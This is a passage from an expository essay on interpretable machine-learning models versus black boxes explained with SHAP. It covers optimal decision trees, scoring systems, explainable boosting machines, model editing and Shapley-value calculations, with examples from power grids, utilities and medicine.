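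An engineer who ranks manholes by score could face the same difficulty when a crew reports water in one of them. If the score is a sum of five terms and none concerns flooding, the engineer can move the manhole up the list. If the score comes from a black box, recent rain may already have raised it, and the engineer risks counting the rain twice or not at all. A list of the black box's features would help a little, but it would not show how much the rain had changed the score.

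Models with many features also give people more chances to make data-entry errors. Rudin, in lecture slides also titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS uses 137 factors that someone enters by hand. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%, compared with about 5% for a model with five features. This argument supports short models, whether or not they are readable, and it matters most where people type the data, as New York's dispatchers did. However, each feature in a short model carries more weight, so a single failed sensor can do more damage.

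The air-quality case is closer to a public utility's work. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from BreezoMeter, a company whose machine-learned model was proprietary. Rudin recounts that the model rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerous and residents were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer. Rudin adds that outsiders will never find out what went wrong.

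The complaint about secrecy is fair. But the cause of the error is unknown, so the case can't show that the model's complexity was to blame, or that a readable model fitted to the same data would have done better. A routine comparison with the public index could also have exposed the error without anyone reading the model.

### What "when feasible" concedes

Rudin's rule applies only where an interpretable model does as well as a black box. In 2018 she had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she accepted that some might exist. By 2025 she had a clearer account of where to expect them, based on a distinction between noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and non-noisy ones, in which the inputs determine the answer. Predicting manhole fires is a noisy problem because one manhole may catch fire while another with an identical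 record does not. Detecting a chair in a photograph is non-noisy, since the photograph either contains one or doesn't.

When a problem is noisy, many quite different models tend to perform about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Some of these models are likely to be simple. Rudin does not dispute that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing, which are not noisy problems.

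Predicting equipment failure is plainly noisy and forecasting demand is largely so, but inspecting photographs of power lines is not. The rule also does not cover the language models that now summarise alarms, since Rudin told AIhub that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for them.

Security assessment, which includes predicting whether the grid would survive the loss of a line, is among the most consequential uses of a model in a control room, but the case for short models is weaker here. A model trained to imitate a grid simulator has an almost noise-free task, because the simulator always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Rudin's theory therefore gives little reason to expect a short model to do as well as a more complex one.

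Rudin also accepts black boxes where mistakes do little harm, and where a person can check or correct the output afterwards. Her example in AIhub is software that outlines organs in medical images for a person to correct. This exception could cover much of infrastructure. An operator who can test a model's switching plan in a simulator before using it may not need to read the model. A demand forecast is different because nobody can check it until the day it covers.

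Interpretable models also take more work to build. A model is harder to fit when it has to stay short or respect physical knowledge, and someone who knows the plant has to decide which features and limits make sense. Rudin argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting, but acknowledges that many organisations have no one with the training. A large grid company could hire such people, but a small waterworks would more likely buy a finished product with whatever kind of model the vendor offered.

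To judge whether one model performs "as well" as another under Rudin's rule, a utility should first choose a measure of performance that gives weight to rare, dangerous days, because a yearly average can hide a failure on the coldest morning.

### Vendors' trade secrets

Vendors may object that competitors can copy a model that customers can read. Rudin considers this a major obstacle and sees policy as the only way around it. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, but it is hard to see how anyone could charge for it. Vendors who want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it complex, because outsiders can more easily work out a short formula from its results. In 2026 Rudin told AIhub that interpretable models were still harder to sell.

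This objection is weaker for infrastructure than for products sold to the public. A utility can sign a confidentiality agreement, so its own engineers can read a model that competitors never see. Much of the value may also lie outside the formula. In New York, the hard work was cleaning and joining the records, which another company could not copy by reading a list of weights. Con Edison and Columbia also patented their methods in *Machine learning for power grid* (2014), by Anderson, Huang and colleagues, which made the methods public while protecting them.

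Rudin suggests that a public body could instead pay a lump sum for a model and release it. None of this fully helps a vendor hoping to sell the same short formula to hundreds of utilities. Rudin also concedes that an overly broad mandate could drive some companies away.

The objection also applies to security, because an intruder who knows an anomaly detector's thresholds can try to stay below them. Rudin answers a similar worry about people gaming scores by saying that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should have become more creditworthy. That argument doesn't apply to a waterworks, where an intruder who keeps the tank readings within limits has not made the water any safer. Confidentiality is the better answer here too, since the plant's engineers need to be able to read the detector but the public does not.

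### Whether a readable model invites too much confidence

Understanding a model does not always justify trusting it, though Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that transparency lets managers "understand, and thus trust" a model. A short list of sensible-looking weights may persuade people that a model is correct when it is only plausible. Con Edison's staff caught the neutral-cable feature because it looked absurd to them. They might have left in a wrong feature that matched their expectations.

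An engineer who can edit a model can also remove something true from it, because experts' expectations can be wrong. In the same project, Con Edison's specialists believed that predictions over about 60 days would be useful. Rudin and colleagues found that manhole events were too hard to predict over so short a period, since insulation can take months or years to fail, and changed the period to a year.

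Rudin replies in her lecture slides, discussing a short score for seizure risk in hospital patients. She notes that doctors who can read the score can decide whether to trust it and adjust it for facts outside the database, but they won't necessarily do this well. The New York team's practice is a better reply. The team read its models and also tested them on later events, so a plausible but useless ranking would have failed the Bronx test. The risk of false confidence doesn't justify using a black box either, because a convincing chart beside one can create the same risk and leaves the engineer less to check.

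### What people in the industry ask for

Grid operators' demands are looser than Rudin's. In their 2025 talk, Tirupati and Fu listed "interpretable" and "traceable" among the requirements for ERCOT's applications, alongside reliable, reproducible and trustworthy. Their reasons included regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial consequences and keeping the power on. An organisation with those concerns wants to be able to explain a decision months later, perhaps to a power company that disputes a price, whereas Rudin mainly wants engineers to find the fault before it does harm. ERCOT also uses "interpretable" more broadly than she does, given that its battery forecast averages seven types of model.

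Murali Bisa, who designs AI systems for utilities, comes closer to Rudin's position in T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*. Bisa recommends interpretable models over opaque deep learning for safety-critical grid operations, and argues that a model should not make recommendations affecting reliability if nobody can explain its logic to an auditor. Part of the concern is that operators' approval of a switching sequence means little if they can't tell why the system proposed it. But Bisa also asks for a confidence score and an explanation with every output in tasks such as locating faults, and a utility could try to meet this request by adding SHAP to a black box.

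## How interpretable models are built, checked and corrected

Rudin's argument depends on methods that can produce a short, accurate model and let an engineer correct it. Most of these methods work on tables of named features, such as load, temperature and oil level. The main ones produce decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and generalized additive models.

### Decision trees and rule lists

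Each path through a decision tree's questions ends in a leaf, which gives the answer. The standard programs, CART and C4.5, are greedy. They pick the question that best separates the training cases, do the same within each branch, and never revisit an earlier choice. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) point out in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that a poor question near the top can take many extra questions to undo, which makes the tree longer and less accurate.

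Hu and colleagues instead search for the tree d that minimises

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λH(d),

where ℓ is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, H is its number of leaves and λ is the price of a leaf. Rudin describes λ as the accuracy one would give up to make the model one term shorter. With λ = 0.01, a five-leaf tree with 8% errors scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. It beats a nine-leaf tree with 6% errors, which scores 0.15.

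With ten yes-or-no features, there are about 5 million trees up to three questions deep and about 9 × 10²⁰ up to four questions deep, so the program cannot check them all. Instead, it uses a method called branch and bound. It fixes some leaves of a tree, and any larger tree that keeps those leaves will make at least the same errors and have at least as many leaves. If the fixed leaves of a five-leaf tree already misclassify 9% of all cases, no extension can score below 0.14. Once the program has found a tree that scores 0.13, it can discard all those extensions without examining them. When it has nothing left to examine, it has proved that its best tree is optimal.

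A proof that a decision tree is optimal for its size helps a designer work out why it performs badly. If a greedy program returns a five-leaf tree with 15% errors, the program may have searched badly, or five leaves may be too few. If the tree is provably optimal, more searching won't help, and the designer needs more leaves, better features or another kind of model. But the proof covers only the training data. If someone mislabelled the records, the optimal tree will reproduce the mislabelling as closely as its size allows.

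The penalty per leaf can prevent a tree from giving a rare event its own leaf. Each leaf must classify at least a share λ of all training cases correctly, because otherwise removing it would improve the total score. With λ = 0.01 and a year of hourly records, that is 88 hours, so a dangerous cold spell of 40 hours could never have its own leaf. A designer can lower λ or give errors on rare cases more weight. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, extended the method to objectives that suit unbalanced data, such as how well a tree ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones.

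The program must first turn numerical features such as temperature and load into yes-or-no questions. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) places a possible threshold between every two neighbouring values in the data. A temperature record with 400 different values then yields 399 questions, which makes an exact search slow. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a recent compromise called SPLIT, which searches exactly for the upper questions and greedily near the leaves. They also report several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones.

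A rule list is a chain of conditions checked in order. For a transformer, it might recommend an inspection if the oil has run hotter than 90 °C. If not, it would still recommend one if the load exceeded the rating on more than three days and the unit is over 40 years old. Otherwise, it would not recommend one. The objective is the same as for trees, with rules in place of leaves. Rudin reports that CORELS, a program for finding optimal rule lists, took less than a minute on the Florida arrest data. Long lists are harder to read than they look, because the tenth rule applies only to cases that met none of the first nine.

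### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives each condition a small whole number of points and adds them up. A transformer might get 3 points for rising gas levels in its oil, 2 for hot oil and 1 for repeated overloads, and lose 1 for a new cooling fan. A table then converts the total into a probability of failure. A field engineer can work out the score by hand and see how much one doubtful reading contributes.

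It is tempting to fit ordinary weights and round them, but this can destroy the model. Three warning signs with weights of 0.4 each would all round to zero, although together they more than triple the odds of failure. Rudin describes a program that chooses the whole numbers directly by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ),

where each bⱼ is a whole number from −10 to 10, xᵢⱼ is feature j of case i, and yᵢ is +1 if the case ended in failure and −1 if it did not. The first part is the usual penalty in logistic regression, which grows when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. The second charges for every feature used. Whole numbers make the problem much harder, because the program cannot move smoothly from one solution to a better one.

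### Generalized additive models and the explainable boosting machine

Trees and scores treat a continuous quantity as a few steps. A generalized additive model can follow its whole range. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a baseline and each f is a curve for one feature. For a demand forecast, g usually leaves the number as it is, and the terms are in megawatts. For a probability p, g is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, and log-odds of −3 to about 5%. To turn a total s back into a probability, one computes 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

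By convention, each term's curve averages zero over the training data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues note in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that an engineer can therefore delete a term without changing the average prediction. A value above zero also means that the feature raises the prediction relative to the average case.

Separate curves cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of features. For example, heat matters more to a power line that is already heavily loaded. Designers can add pairwise terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which can be viewed as a heat map with one feature on each axis. Because there are many possible pairs, the program keeps only the most useful ones. A hospital model by Caruana and colleagues had 46 features and used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

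When a model has pairwise terms, a program could move part of the temperature effect from the temperature curve into the temperature-and-load map without changing any prediction, so two models that make the same predictions could show different curves. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a step called purification that prevents this by keeping the whole effect of a single feature in that feature's own curve.

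The explainable boosting machine is a widely used program for fitting such models, and despite its name it produces an inherently interpretable model. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced it, describes a loop that works on one feature at a time. For a demand forecast, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Set b to the average demand and every curve to zero.
2. For each past hour, calculate the residual, which is the actual demand minus the current prediction.
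3. Fit a very small tree to the residuals using temperature alone. The tree divides the temperature range into a few bands and gives each a correction.
4. Add a small fraction of those corrections to the temperature curve.
5. Recalculate the residuals and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first.

The program then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining error and fits their heat maps in the same way. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), the default settings allow three leaves per tree, add 1% of each correction and run for up to 25,000 rounds. These settings also mix the fixed rotation with "greedy" steps.

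The small steps matter when features are correlated. Temperature and month carry much of the same information, so if the program took full steps, it would attribute nearly all of their shared effect to whichever came first. Small steps divide the effect between them. This makes the curves less arbitrary, but it may also spread one physical effect over several curves, which complicates editing.

The finished curve is a series of steps, which the program uses as a lookup table. It finds the band that contains today's temperature and reads off a number. To show how certain each step is, the program fits several copies of the model to resampled data and draws the spread as error bars. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to calculate such error bars for every curve with less computation. A designer can use them to judge whether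 a bump in the curve is likely to be noise. They don't reveal errors that run through all the data, because every resample contains the same errors.

### Monotonic and physical constraints

Engineers often know the direction of a relationship before they see any data. If nothing else changes, more load cannot make a line less likely to overload. A monotonic constraint builds this into the model by preventing the predicted risk of overload from falling as load rises. Some relationships reverse direction. People use more electricity in both cold and hot weather, so the designer can require the curve of demand against temperature to fall up to about 18 °C and rise above it.

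Such constraints also work on models that are otherwise opaque. Rudin describes a spectrum from models people can follow completely to "lightly constrained" ones. If a neural network is constrained to be monotonic in load, an engineer can rely on that one property, though the rest of the calculation remains unreadable.

Physical laws are harder to impose on a model than a direction. *Contingency Analysis with Warm Starter using Probabilistic Graphical Model* (Li, Pandey and Pileggi, 2023) surveys attempts to keep the outputs of learned models consistent with the physics of power flow. Some researchers build upper and lower limits into the network, some add a penalty for physically impossible outputs during training, and others move each output to the nearest physically possible one. The paper concludes that most popular strategies do not rigorously guarantee that the outputs will satisfy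 the nonlinear constraints. A penalty only discourages violations, so a designer still has to check the outputs.

They also found that many models leave out how the lines are connected. Such a model works for only one layout of the grid, and the layout changes when an operator opens a switch. A readable model with the same omission would fail in the same way, but an engineer could notice that none of its terms refers to the layout.

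### Decision trees in grid security assessment

Louis Wehenkel and colleagues began applying decision trees to grid security assessment in the late 1980s, long before the current debate. Engineers simulate thousands of operating states in advance, label each as secure or insecure, and train a tree on the results. Operators then only have to answer a few questions about the current state, instead of running slow calculations in the control room. The work continued for decades. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) cites Wehenkel's 1998 book on the subject and several tree-based studies from 2010 to 2015.

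*Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) describes several of these uses. One group trained a tree offline and applied it to live grid measurements, and another periodically updated a tree for voltage problems. Other researchers used trees to choose corrective actions or to recognise when a failing grid should split into islands. Operators can use a tree's thresholds as operating limits. For example, if the grid is secure while the flow on a certain line stays below 800 megawatts, the operator knows to keep it below that level, and engineers can build the limit into the program that schedules generators.

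"Oblique" trees test weighted combinations of features, such as whether 0.6 times one flow plus 0.4 times another exceeds 700 megawatts. They can need fewer tests, but each test is harder to understand, which is partly why Hu and colleagues excluded them. The earlier trees also came from grids with little renewable generation, so their thresholds may not hold on today's grids and engineers would have to repeat the simulations.

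Control rooms still rely on physical simulation for much of this work. Li and colleagues report that ERCOT runs its real-time analysis of possible outages every five minutes, and that NERC requires one at least every 30 minutes. Researchers now also use more complex models alongside decision trees. *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) cites deep neural networks and random forests, which combine many trees. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (July 2026) used a large model pre-trained on tables of data. Other researchers have tried to keep some of a tree's readability, as in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024).

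Researchers have also returned to trees for control. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained a small tree to imitate a more complex controller that decides how to connect lines at substations. The tree performed as well as a much larger random forest, and engineers can translate its first questions into operating rules. But in one scenario a line's loading rose above 1.2 times its limit, probably because the tree did not distinguish finely enough between similar states. Although engineers can read every question in the tree, the paper still recommends limits on its actions, checks against possible outages and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

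### The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

The best-known case for editable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Caruana and colleagues recount that one of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying.

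Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A hospital that used predictions based on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what similar patterns might remain. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually prompt care. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma effect, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

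Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model clearly showed the asthma effect again. It also showed apparent benefits from chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised and which may have the same cause. These two findings are better evidence for readable models than the asthma effect alone, because researchers already knew to look for asthma.

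In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) writes that the model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas a doctor wants to know what would happen without it.

### Correcting a model of overload risk

Operators intervene too, so the same mistake can arise on a power grid. The following example is illustrative. Each morning, an additive model uses the forecast load and air temperature to estimate the probability that a line will overload that afternoon. On a day with high load and a temperature of 38 °C, it calculates

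−3.0 (baseline) + 1.2 (load) − 0.6 (temperature) = −2.4,

which corresponds to a probability of 8%. The temperature term is negative only because operators cut the load on past hot days before the line could overload.

The designer can see the flaw by plotting the model's temperature curve, which rises gently to 33 °C and then drops below zero. This contradicts physics, because hot air cools a line less and so reduces the current it can safely carry. The designer then looks up the hottest days in the control-room log and finds that operators intervened. The model correctly predicts what happens when operators step in, but they need to know what will happen if they don't.

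The designer cannot get the right value from the past records. One option is to set the term to zero, as physicians have done with asthma. A better one is for engineers to rerun past hot days in a simulator without the load cuts, whereas doctors cannot withhold treatment to find out how dangerous asthma is. Suppose the simulator runs support a value of +0.9 at 38 °C. The total becomes −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.9, and the probability rises to 29%.

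When retested on the historical records, the corrected model will look worse, because it predicts overloads on hot days when operators prevented them. The designer should therefore compare its hot-day predictions with the simulations and with any real hot days on which nobody intervened. Predictions for cooler days should be unchanged, since the edit affected only the upper end of one curve. The average predicted risk will rise, but the designer should not lower the baseline to compensate, because the old average was low partly as a result of the interventions.

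The edit can go wrong if other features carry part of the same pattern. Suppose the model also has a term for the month, and the program has given July −0.4 because most of the load cuts happened then. Correcting only the temperature curve would leave that term in place, and a July day at 38 °C would get 21% instead of 29%. If the July term is instead positive because it already includes some of the real danger of heat, adding the full +0.9 to the temperature curve counts that part twice. Pairwise terms raise a similar problem, since the program fitted them to what the old curves left unexplained.

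Deleting the temperature feature and refitting would not be safe, because the program could then rebuild much of the pattern from the month and the hour. It would often be better to correct the data, using simulated outcomes for days with load cuts, and then refit the whole model. This lets the program divide the effect among the correlated features again, and it lasts longer than a manual edit, which the next routine refit would erase. Whether the company edits the model or corrects the data, it has to keep recording interventions, because operators who act on the corrected warnings will produce more hot days without overloads.

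### Tools for editing, and their dangers

Early users edited such models by writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets users select part of a curve with the mouse and drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line across it or make it monotonic. The program recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit and keeps a history in which users can give their reasons and undo changes. The InterpretML software has since added its own editing commands, including scale(), as *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) describes.

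GAM Changer also helps users notice correlated features. When a user selects part of a curve, the program compares the affected cases with the full data, feature by feature, and lists the largest differences first. An engineer who selected the hottest days would probably see July and August near the top of the list.

Wang and colleagues used it on the pneumonia data. Their model gave patients over 100 a much lower risk than people 20 years younger, so they raised the end of the age curve to the level just before it. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but among the 28 patients the edit affected, it turned two correct predictions into false alarms. An edit like this barely changes averages over a whole data set, so a designer has to test the affected cases separately.

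Edits also require judging which errors matter more. In a model of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in children, a physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings, even though many were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm was safer than a missed case. Staff in a control room that already has too many alarms might reasonably decide otherwise.

Experts can also disagree about whether a curve is wrong. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave people with almost no debt a worse score than people with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because such people had little experience with credit, but two of them said they would remove it anyway. One participant worried that anybody could add whatever relationship they wanted. An auditor can see such changes in the edit history, but the history cannot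 prevent bad ones.

In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) trained an explainable boosting machine to find storm clouds in satellite images, then edited it to pick out the tall cloud tops associated with severe weather. One of the model's curves had a strange spike at low brightness. They first attributed it to the shadows of these clouds, then found that it came from small, low clouds and other dark areas, so they flattened it. After all the edits, the model found 14% of the labelled storm pixels, up from 7%, and 49% of its detections were correct, down from 52%. These figures are only a rough guide because the labels marked storms in general rather than tall cloud tops.

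Mitchell and colleagues found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse on new images. They recommend making the first round of edits on the training data before checking a separate validation set. They also advise against making a major change because of a single case, and suggest tying each edit to a physical reason where possible.

### Where readability runs out

Caruana and colleagues built a second hospital model to predict whether patients would soon return. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to inspect, so the researchers listed the terms that contributed most to each patient's score. These contributions are exact because the model adds them to get the score, but each list covers only one patient. An engineer reading such lists for a grid model could miss a bad curve that matters only on rare days. Sorting terms by average importance has the same weakness.

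A short model can still be unreadable if nobody understands its features. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) notes that explainable boosting machines cannot work directly on raw images and need features that people can name and plot. Someone has to create those features first. A water company could compress 200 sensor readings into five statistical summaries and build a four-question tree on them, but the opaque part of the model would then be the step that computes the summaries, and asking whether the third summary exceeds 1.7 would tell an engineer very little.

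A model can be easy to read and still be wrong. In the pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range with no data because the hospitals had recorded normal heart rates as zero. The flat section might have looked reasonable, but Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem because the curve as a whole had an odd shape. A sensor that reports zero when offline could cause the same problem in a plant. If the resulting curve looked normal, an engineer could find the error only by checking the raw data.

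## The case for complex models explained with Shapley values

Many infrastructure problems involve dozens of interacting features, and a model that captures them all is seldom short enough to read. Engineers who favour complex models accept this and would rely on Shapley values to explain the model's output. Designers could use these values to check the model and learn about the system, and control room operators could see which conditions pushed a forecast up or down.

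Hamilton, Stiasny and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* that learned models for the grid are already accurate and fast, but that a lack of trustworthy explanations limits their use in critical work. They think SHAP could provide those explanations. Engineers could then compare models on more than accuracy, look inside a complex model for simpler operating rules, and improve the training data where explanations contradict each other.

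Defenders prefer SHAP to other attribution methods largely because of a mathematical result from 1953.

### Dividing a payout among players

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a group's earnings fairly when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Suppose there are n players, and a value function v gives the amount v(S) that any coalition S of them would earn. The Shapley value of player i is

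φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula therefore lets the players join one at a time in every possible order, records what i adds each time, and takes the average.

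Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
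- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

All four Shapley properties have practical uses on a grid. Efficiency means that the megawatts on an operator's chart add up to the forecast. Linearity helps when a utility averages several models, as ERCOT does for its battery forecast. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses linearity to explain a weighted average of two neural networks. The method calculates attributions for each network separately, then combines them using the same weights as for the forecasts.

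Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 using a slightly different set of properties. One of them, consistency, says that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's share must not fall. Lundberg and Lee wrote that consistency made the symmetry condition unnecessary. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and shows that the uniqueness result holds once symmetry is restored. The SHAP values do not change, but anyone who defends SHAP as the only possible rule has to assume symmetry separately.

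### From players to features

In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output for one case, f(x), is the payout. A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known. But a forecasting model cannot run on load alone if it also expects a temperature, so someone has to decide what it would predict with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee's answer was

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

the model's average output over all cases that share the known values. When no features are known, this is the average prediction, which serves as the baseline. When all are known, it is f(x).

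Whitehouse and colleagues note that the most widely used software now calculates something else:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X₋S) ].

The newer definition keeps the known features at their actual values and fills in the others with values drawn from the reference data, whether or not the combination is realistic. For a night of −12 °C, the original definition would fill in the hour and the load from other nights that cold, while the newer one might take them from an afternoon in July. The two definitions agree when the features are independent but can differ a lot when they are correlated. Shapley's theorem doesn't determine which definition to use, because it applies to any value function.

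### An overload warning worked by hand

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a power line will overload. The baseline is a single reference case, with normal load and a neighbouring line in service, for which the model estimates a 5% risk. The estimate rises to 25% with high load alone, 15% with only the neighbouring line out, and 65% with both. Today both have happened, and the operator wants to know how much each contributed to the increase of 60 percentage points.

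There are only two orders in which to introduce the changes:

| Order | Points added by high load | Points added by the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Load first | 25 − 5 = 20 | 65 − 25 = 40 |
| Outage first | 65 − 15 = 50 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The attribution therefore gives load 35 points and the outage 25, for a total of 60. If the model had a third input that never affected its output, such as the day of the week, that input would get zero.

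High load alone adds 20 points, and the outage alone adds 10. The remaining 30 points appear only when both occur, because power from the lost line moves onto a line that is already heavily loaded. The Shapley value splits these 30 points equally, so load gets 35 (20 + 15) and the outage gets 25 (10 + 15).

The equal split is reasonable, since neither change could have produced the 30 points alone, but it hides how much restoring the neighbouring line would lower the risk, which the operator may need to know. A model in which high load always added 35 points and an outage always added 25 would produce the same chart. Restoring the line would lower the risk from 65% to 40% in that model, but to 25% in this one. SHAP software can report interactions separately, which would distinguish the two models, but a standard bar chart leaves them out. The shares also depend on the baseline. If the reference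 case already had the line out, load would get all of the remaining 50 points.

### Calculating the values

The two-feature example needed four model outputs. A model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, so an exact calculation for 66 features would involve about 7 × 10¹⁹ of them, with the model's output for each usually averaged over many reference cases. Practical methods avoid most of this computation.

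The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is sampling. A program draws a random reference case and a random order of features, then switches the features to today's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's estimated Shapley value is the average of its recorded changes over many draws. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as much computing.

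KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear formula with one yes-or-no variable per feature, showing whether the coalition includes that feature. A coalition of s features out of n gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five, because very small and very large coalitions show most clearly what a single feature does. If the program used every coalition and forced the total to match the forecast, the fitted coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Van Batenburg supplies a full proof of this, which Lundberg and Lee's paper lacked.

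TreeSHAP works only on models made of decision trees, but it needs no sampling. Each path through a tree involves few features, so the algorithm can calculate the share of coalitions that would end at each leaf. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add up the results from hundreds of trees. Computing time grows with the size of the trees instead of doubling with each new feature. According to *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), this speed is part of why SHAP has become so common in solar forecasting. TreeSHAP is exact only in that it calculates the chosen value function without sampling error.

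Neural networks have no equivalent shortcut, so designers usually approximate the Shapley values. They can also reduce the number of features to be explained. In *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jutte and Odyurt (2026) broke an electrical signal into five components that an engineer would recognise, such as its level and its peaks. Five components form only 32 coalitions, so they could calculate every one.

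### From single forecasts to the whole model

One attribution explains one output, so to describe a model as a whole, designers calculate attributions for thousands of cases and combine them. The usual measure of a feature's overall importance is its mean absolute SHAP value, which ignores signs so that a feature that adds 50 megawatts on some days and removes 50 on others doesn't average to zero. A dependence plot shows each case as a dot, with the feature's value on one axis and its SHAP value on the other, and the result looks much like a curve from an additive model. The dots would lie exactly on the curve if the model were additive without pairwise terms, but in a complex model they scatter vertically because the same temperature can matter more or less depending on the other features.

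A feature's overall importance can mislead an operator about a particular hour. In a small test grid that Hamilton and colleagues studied, one generator mattered more across all scenarios, but another had eight times as much influence on the scenario they examined in detail. Averages can also hide features that matter only in emergencies. In a 2021 model of grid frequency, inertia had a negligible effect on average, but it mattered in Britain when it was extremely low.

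These summaries also depend on a limited sample of data, and charts rarely show the resulting uncertainty. Whitehouse and colleagues found no existing way to calculate confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP values, so they derived one. The 2026 study of US load forecasting used a simpler check. It took 500 reference cases spread across seasons and temperatures, resampled them 20 times, and measured how much the ranking of features changed.

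### Comparing attributions with known physics

Hamilton and colleagues tested SHAP on a problem where they knew the right answer. They simulated 1,001 operating states of a small grid with three generators and nine connection points, using a simplified linear calculation of power flow. Two generators varied independently between 0 and 500 megawatts, and the third made up the difference. For each line, they trained a model to predict the flow, using the outputs of the two independent generators as inputs. The models were gradient-boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it.

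The model's average prediction for one line was −102.3 megawatts, where the minus sign gives the direction of flow. In one scenario, the first of two generators was running at 267.8 megawatts, close to its average, and shifted the prediction by −10.2 megawatts. The second was running at only 15 megawatts and shifted it by +82.6. The prediction was therefore −102.3 − 10.2 + 82.6 = −29.9 megawatts.

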